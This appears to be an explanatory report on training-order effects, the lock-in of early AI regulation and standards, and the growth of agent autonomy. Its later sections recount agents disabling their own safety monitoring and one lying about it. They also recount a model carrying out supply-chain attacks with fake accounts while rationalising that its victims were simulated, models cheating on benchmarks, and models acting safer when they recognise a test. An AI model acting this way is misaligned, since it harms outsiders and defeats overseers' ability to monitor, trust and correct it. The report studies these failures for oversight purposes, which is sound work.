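Training has high path dependence if small early differences, such as which data come first, lead to a different final model, and low path dependence if the model ends up much the same anyway. Each has advantages for safety. With high path dependence, a developer who found good values halfway through training could expect them to last, but two companies with slightly different recipes might get very different models. With low path dependence, a recipe that worked at one company should work at another, but a change late in training could mean that the results of an early check no longer hold.

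In the cleanest test, *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a partly trained model with about 1 billion parameters two batches of text, each of 500 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). One batch was ordinary web text, and the other contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. Some copies got this safety text first and others got it last. All the copies then had identical training, first in following instructions and then in giving answers that people prefer. That last stage tends to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so Lu and colleagues measured how far the refusal rate fell.

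| Set of harmful requests | Fall in refusals, safety text first | Fall in refusals, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 points | 2.6 points |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 points | 25.2 points |
| XSTest | 50.7 points | 34.8 points |

This is path dependence in Page's strict sense, because the two groups of models received the same text and only the order differed. The average fall was about 36 points when the safety text came first and 21 points when it came last.

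The effect was fragile, however. In a related comparison, Lu and colleagues ended some models' training with only safety text and others' with only web text. The safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusals when the model had already read 49 billion tokens, 3 points when it had read 504 billion, and about half a point when it had read 4 trillion. The 500 million tokens of safety text equalled 1 per cent of the earlier training in the first case and about 0.01 per cent in the last. Keeping the share at 1 per cent would take 40 billion tokens of safety text for the largest run. The protected models were also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

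### Early values and late refusals

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person moral reflections to about 10 per cent of the documents a model read. Some models got the reflections from the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and others got the same reflections only in its final phase. The early group made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, such as whether to report faked results from a trial of a life-saving drug. Its lead was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion that had read five times as much text.

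Late reflections worked as well as early ones, or slightly better, for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful). The two experiments may therefore not conflict, because Lu and colleagues measured refusals, which seem to depend on the text a model was trained on most recently, while Minder and colleagues found their early advantage in broader values. The amount of safety text also differed. One team kept it fixed as training grew, and the other spread it through a tenth of the documents.

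Tice and colleagues found a smaller advantage for starting early. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on extra stories and articles about AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations. Before any further training, this cut the rate at which a model chose the misaligned option in test questions from 45 to 9 per cent. After further training, the rate was 13.2 per cent for models that got the extra text throughout pretraining and 15.2 per cent for models that got about a tenth as much, all in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. Many of the stories closely resembled the test questions, which may be why late exposure was enough here but not for Minder's dilemmas.

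Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra stories about AI behaving badly, which raised its rate of misaligned choices to 51 per cent. But after the same later training as the other models, it made fewer misaligned choices than a model that had read no extra stories. This may be because a model has to recognise bad behaviour before later training can steer it away.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time depends on how people will use the model. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, and began adding rewritten harmful material, refusals and warning labels at the start, after 20 per cent or after 60 per cent of training. They trained another model only on safe text. When the models generated text in the usual way, starting after 20 or 60 per cent generally worked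 best, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before later training. Adding the material from the start worked best with a method that uses the warning labels to discard dangerous drafts. An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment does not isolate timing as well as Lu's swap does. However, more safety data did not consistently make the models safer.

### How long the effects last

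The effects of safety training can last without the order of training mattering much. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models to act as agents on simulated tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a drug without giving the new dose, and a safe agent checks the medical records first. When Plaut trained the models for safety and then for helpfulness, 84 per cent of the safety gains survived. Training in the reverse order left the models about as safe as safety training alone. Both orders produced fairly safe agents, which suggests only modest path dependence. In both orders, the agents became less helpful as they became safer.

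Order can also matter within safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested training in stages and measured how strongly it suppressed unsafe text well after the opening words of an answer. The average score rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This stronger suppression makes it harder for an attacker to get a dangerous answer by supplying a harmless-looking beginning.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against lasting early effects. In its experiment, a small amount of later training overrode a far larger amount of earlier training. Baines and colleagues gave a model of about 110 billion parameters 190 million tokens of text about an imaginary shipping service whose dispatchers follow a fair-trade charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money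 led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later favoured different choices, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

The altered model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before in conversation. In Lu's experiment, too, the models looked almost identical in standard tests until the last stage of training made them diverge. A developer relying on ordinary tests could therefore miss the effects of a bad order until they caused trouble.

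Once somebody notices a problem, fixing it can be easy. Minder and colleagues gave their finished models further training on chemistry lessons, and the share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. When they mixed in original safety data equal to 5 per cent of the lessons, the share stayed at about 2 per cent. Unlike a whole society, a company can also start again and use a better order when it trains its next model.

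These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and most left out the long reinforcement learning that companies now use, so the size of the effects in leading models is unknown. The experiments do show that order can matter in training and that developers can choose it. For a bad order to last, its effects would have to pass from one model to the next, which could happen because AI now writes some of the training material for new AI. Minder and colleagues used a Qwen model to write the moral reflections they trained on, so the new models could have learned any fault in its judgement from their first day of training.

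## How lasting AI's early institutional choices have been

Laws, regulators and industry standards usually take longer to replace than a badly trained model, which a company can replace within months. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argued that Arthur's account of how technologies get locked in fits politics at least as well.

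### Why institutions resist change

A new agency needs staff and procedures before it can regulate, and the companies it oversees need time to learn its rules. If lawmakers replaced it with a better agency, officials and companies would have to repeat this work before anyone benefited. The need to coordinate also makes switching harder, because a company would rather fill in one form that every state accepts than several different ones. The first form to spread therefore has an advantage over a better one that comes later.

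Unlike Arthur's car makers, political winners can also make rules for everyone else. For example, a party that wins office can change the election laws in its own favour. Pierson thinks small differences in power can grow this way until the weaker side stops openly resisting.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that markets rarely stay stuck with a bad technology, because the owner of a better one can pay early buyers to adopt it. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a good institution and collect the profits. A badly run agency seldom faces a rival that takes its customers, and voters struggle to tell which part of a government caused a bad result. Politicians also face the drawbacks of a reform immediately, while the benefits may come after they have left office. In 1981, President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, considered a pension shortfall expected around 2010 "some other guy's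 problem" and so declined to tackle it.

Lawmakers often make their own work hard to undo, in case their opponents win the next election. A US president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a law normally takes the House, the Senate and the president. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of supporting reversal, the order has a 50 per cent chance of being revoked and the law a 12.5 per cent chance of being repealed.

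Pierson's best support for the importance of sequence is his point about power. A group that takes office before its rivals have organised can write the rules they must organise under. His urn example, which Page also used, is weaker support because swapping the order of two draws changes nothing.

Pierson's evidence also allows for change. He cites research on 40 large American voluntary associations founded before 1900. Ten still enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (0.5 per cent for single-sex groups) a century or more after their founding, and the other 30 did not. Governments can also force everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it went metric. Pierson thinks this worked because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting people to move together.

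### Company promises that became state law

In 2023, governments could have made companies get a licence before releasing a powerful model. OpenAI openly supported the idea, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Companies instead wrote their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months.

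The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law in September, requires developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. According to the bill's preamble, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. The law makes it hard for a company to have no framework, but the company can still weaken the one it has fairly easily. It chooses its own danger thresholds and can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

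Earlier proposals in California would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but the final law left both out.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, little more than a week after President Trump issued an executive order intended to take AI regulation away from the states, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports. Lawmakers then repealed that version and replaced it with one much closer to California's law. Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches the Californian text almost word for word, including the sentence about voluntary frameworks. However, New York's deadline for reporting a serious incident is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in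 California.

Illinois went further with SB 315 in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). So another state adopted the audits that California dropped, ten months later. Later lawmakers could build on the text of the early choice and still add requirements to it.

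Abandoning the frameworks would not yet waste much public money. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's new AI office only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers will pay the AI office's running costs.

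The greater obstacle is that the present system suits the companies it covers. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. Under a licensing system, companies would no longer choose what to promise, and they would probably resist the change.

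### A threshold that outlived its order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", meaning individual calculations. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025. California and New York then used the same number and phrase to decide which models their laws cover.

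Lawmakers could have set a lower compute threshold, added a cost test, or based the threshold on what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as high. New York's first version also covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to BillTrack50, but the replacement dropped that test.

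A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations today will need 2 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without the law applying to it. Both states count the computing power used in later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that makes models better agents. They don't count the computing power an agent uses while it works, even though a model given more time to reason can often do harder tasks.

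Changing the numerical threshold would be easy, since it means amending one line and re-sorting models into two groups. From January 2028, New York's office must report every year on any updates it recommends. Switching to a threshold based on abilities would be much harder, because regulators and companies would first have to agree on tests. The numerical threshold has probably lasted because it is simple and everybody already uses it, much as Pierson would expect.

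Part of Biden's policy also survived inside the federal government. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute after the 2023 order. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Companies no longer had to submit their reports, but the government still had a body that could test models.

### Connecting agents to tools

In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Without a shared standard, developers might have needed a separate connector for each pairing of model and tool. Connecting 10 models to 1,000 tools would then take 10,000 connectors, compared with 1,010 under a shared protocol, one for each model and each tool. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, adopted MCP within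 five months. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP over to a body within the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

The first version of MCP had no standard way for a tool to check who was connecting to it. MCP's maintainers added one in March 2025 but made it optional, so a careless operator can still leave a tool open. Each tool also comes with a description in ordinary text for the model to read, and a dishonest developer can hide instructions in it. A new version of the protocol can't fully solve this problem, because the problem comes from how models process text.

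Replacing MCP would require new connectors or an adapter that translates between the two standards. This is the strongest case of lock-in through coordination in AI's record so far, since a better protocol is of little use to a developer if no tools support it. But connectors are usually short programs, and AI agents can write many of them, so AI may be making this kind of lock-in easier to escape. Safeguards that depend on everyone upgrading will be harder to add, as engineers found when they tried to secure internet routing.

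### OpenAI's changing structure

OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit in 2015 so that it would not have to earn money for shareholders. In 2019, it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and removed the cap.

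OpenAI's nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but gave up that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. No comparable officials protected the limit on returns, and investors stood to gain from removing it.

The power dynamics Pierson describes worked against OpenAI's founders. As the company grew, it acquired investors and employees with a large financial interest in changing the original design, and they became powerful enough to get much of what they wanted. A safety promise that depends on a company's own structure may therefore weaken as the company succeeds, unless an outsider can enforce it.

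### Washington's reversals

Federal policy has changed direction more than once. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the approach that came after Biden's order as a "Regulation Sacrifice", based on the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would have overridden state laws for only three years. The override focused on laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax, so it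 would have overridden the state laws while reusing their main idea. By December 2026, none of the three leading proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. The states' position seems to have become harder to reverse as more of them passed laws, although concern about AI also grew over the same period.

The White House announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

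The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards to audit against. They have no deadline for finishing, and the companies could still withdraw. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force. Voluntary frameworks took about two years to become law in California, so the accord could become more permanent than it looks.

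### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three December proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What a developer would need before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet |
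| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that meet government safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would bring back the licensing idea that governments passed over in 2023. The idea's return suggests that the early choice of voluntary frameworks did not rule out stricter rules. However, a bill is much easier to write than to pass. The original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

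The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with AI improving itself. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Assuming the length of task that agents can handle doubles every six months, it would be eight times as long by then.

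### Whether the early rules fit today's agents

California's lawmakers anticipated more capable agents. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments they make of models they use internally, which matters because some of the worst failures of 2026 happened before release.

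The reporting rules fit those failures less well. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means a risk involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, misbehaviour generally counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. New York uses the same definitions, so its 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't help in such a case.

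This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to fix mistakes as they appear, because harmless escapes are the warnings they would need to learn from. Incident reports are also exempt from both states' public-records laws. New York will publish anonymised totals from 2028, but these may come too late to help other developers avoid the same fault.

Lawmakers could close the gap simply by widening one definition, and New York has already shown it can rewrite its law quickly. The law's current version also lets companies meet the incident-reporting rule by following an equally strict federal rule, if the state approves that rule, which would make it easier to move to a national system.

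So far, the choices that needed only one signature or a company's consent have changed fastest, and those that several governments or companies copied have lasted better. But California's law took effect only in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, so neither has faced a determined attempt at repeal. AI may also weaken one of Pierson's reasons for expecting institutions to last. If a bad rule causes harm within two years instead of 30, the politicians who left it in place may still be in office when voters notice.

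The choice of who checks the models looks most likely to become hard to undo. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers because he thinks writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. Verifiers could update their tests faster than Congress can amend a law. But after a few years they would have trained staff, paying clients and a strong interest in keeping the work. Six leading companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and two of the three proposals in Congress rely on independent organisations. If Congress later wanted government evaluators to do the testing, it would have to displace an industry.

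## Which has come first so far: autonomy, interpretability or verification

AI agents already do some paid work well enough that a client would accept it, and computers can check mathematical proofs that run to millions of lines. But no engineer can examine a model's internals and certify that it won't deceive the people it works for. The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire will have to use whatever methods exist in December 2026.

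### Paid work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much freelance work AI agents can do. An agent gets a real client's brief and files for a project such as a floor plan, a ring design or an animated advertisement. Human judges compare its work with a paid professional's. The project counts as automated if the judges find the agent's version at least as good.

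When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5 per cent of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

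A better setup explains part of the rise. By July, the testers were giving each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Clients can use the same setup, so they can still benefit from the gain.

Somebody still has to inspect every result such an agent produces. If its successes are independent, an agent that succeeds on 41.3 per cent of projects has a 1.2 per cent chance of getting five in a row right. In July, AI could not do the inspection. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. Even if the automated judge missed none of the good projects, about two-thirds of those it passed were not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a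 bathroom that it should have modelled in 3D. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look at the geometry, and agents were still poor at operating such software.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures autonomy by the length of task a model can finish. It estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each task, usually a software task, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon.

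Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra's median guess for the best model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

METR's new measurements, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that pace.

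The trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the earlier analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

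How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

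Cheating can make the measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the result at about 11 hours if the runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

Office work is messier than METR's older tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects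 of an employee. METR also asked models to design new AI tests, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Agents do best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Developers improve models by rewarding them for success, which is quick when a program can test for success and slow when a person has to wait months to find out whether a research idea was good. The milestones are therefore not independent. People could check proofs and test programs automatically long before they had capable agents, and those checks helped to produce the agents.

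Automatic checks also make an unreliable agent useful. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, and good tests will pick out an attempt that worked. Autonomy has therefore arrived for software tasks with tests that an agent can't cheat, but only partly for work that needs a human judge.

### Recorded misbehaviour

Agents have also started taking serious actions that nobody asked for. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November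 2026).

Four days after the count reached 19, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

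Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

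The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs some tests with open internet access and some safety filters turned off to learn what models are capable of. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

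These cases come from exercises in which developers told agents to hack something, or from companies' own testing and internal work, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent misbehaves. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use. It also found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to escape oversight.

### Replaying the July attack

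Mythos 5 referred to the people it attacked as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack.

A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces the record with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before the attack and added facts to the summary showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the replies so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would hurt anyone.

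With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 added facts. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 per cent). A plain prohibition was therefore far more effective than evidence of harm. Developers would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might work better.

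Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked often in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The size of this gap depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for its claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks.

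Anthropic found a similar bias in the Python incident. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. Mythos 5 did stop when the evidence was unambiguous.

These results show that interviewing models is a weak safety check, since a model can condemn an action in one conversation and take it in another. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Python incident because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real. Another Anthropic defence, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catches this behaviour in tests. This supports the earlier case for defences that work whatever an agent intends.

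### Models that recognise a test

AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to break into it. AISI counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
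| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-5.5's record of zero attacks is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

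Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5 in this table, but they are also better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Suppose an old model never recognises tests and misbehaves in 10 per cent of them. A new model misbehaves just as often when it suspects nothing, but it recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The new model will misbehave in only 2 per cent of tests and look five times safer, but it will still misbehave in 10 per cent of real tasks.

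Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. If it correctly infers that everything it sees is simulated, it might attack because nobody could get hurt. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure might overstate what it would do on the real internet. It still broke the rules of the exercise. The July incident is a good reason not to dismiss such results, because Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated when they were real.

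Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's own test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra behaved worse than Sol. In Anthropic's replication of the Python incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent or less in AISI's exercises. The tests counted different actions in different situations, which may explain much of the disagreement. Still, a regulator who saw only one of them could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

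Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer Claude models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks better training explains at least some of the improvement, and found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. AISI doesn't think its results can distinguish a better-behaved model from one that is better at spotting tests. Telling the two apart requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behavior, and interpretability is the most obvious source.

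### Amodei's 2027 aim

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bet that a full "MRI for AI", able to diagnose even very advanced systems, would arrive within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He also thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On these dates, AI that capable would arrive before the full "MRI" unless people changed the pace of one or the other.

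A single artificial neuron in a language model usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so it is almost impossible to interpret by itself. Interpretability researchers made some progress by learning to find combinations of neurons that each match one concept, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Dario Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the researchers had mapped perhaps 3 per cent.

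Interpretability researchers had also begun to trace how concepts combine inside a model. When a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", which helps activate "Austin". In another experiment, one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and several other teams identified it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew there was a flaw to find, which an engineer checking a new model would not know.

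The 2026 incidents were a harder test of interpretability. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude appeared to have attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Interpretability is supposed to help show whether a model believes what it says. Anthropic's researchers had the model, the complete record of its actions and their own tools for reading its internals, but their analysis only "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements conflicted with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

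This evidence from inside the model is better than none, but it would not have settled the question. The strongest evidence came from editing the record and running the model again, which is a behavioural method. Anthropic's auditing before release had also not revealed misalignment this severe. The 2027 aim of reliably detecting most problems would surely include detecting a model willing to attack strangers, so that aim was still some way off in the summer of 2026.

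System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain some evidence from inside the models. For its September 2025 card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for internal patterns associated with recognising a test and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good conduct had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. If researchers could find and suppress these patterns reliably, they could correct for much of the problem that makes AISI's table hard to interpret.

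Investigators still rely mostly on models' behaviour and written reasoning. The findings discussed earlier from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra all concern what the model does and writes. Anthropic says it investigated the incidents primarily by reading its models' actions and reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues also relied heavily on written reasoning, and could not have understood the July attack without it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI systems in use, classes monitoring a model's internal activity as "research-stage".

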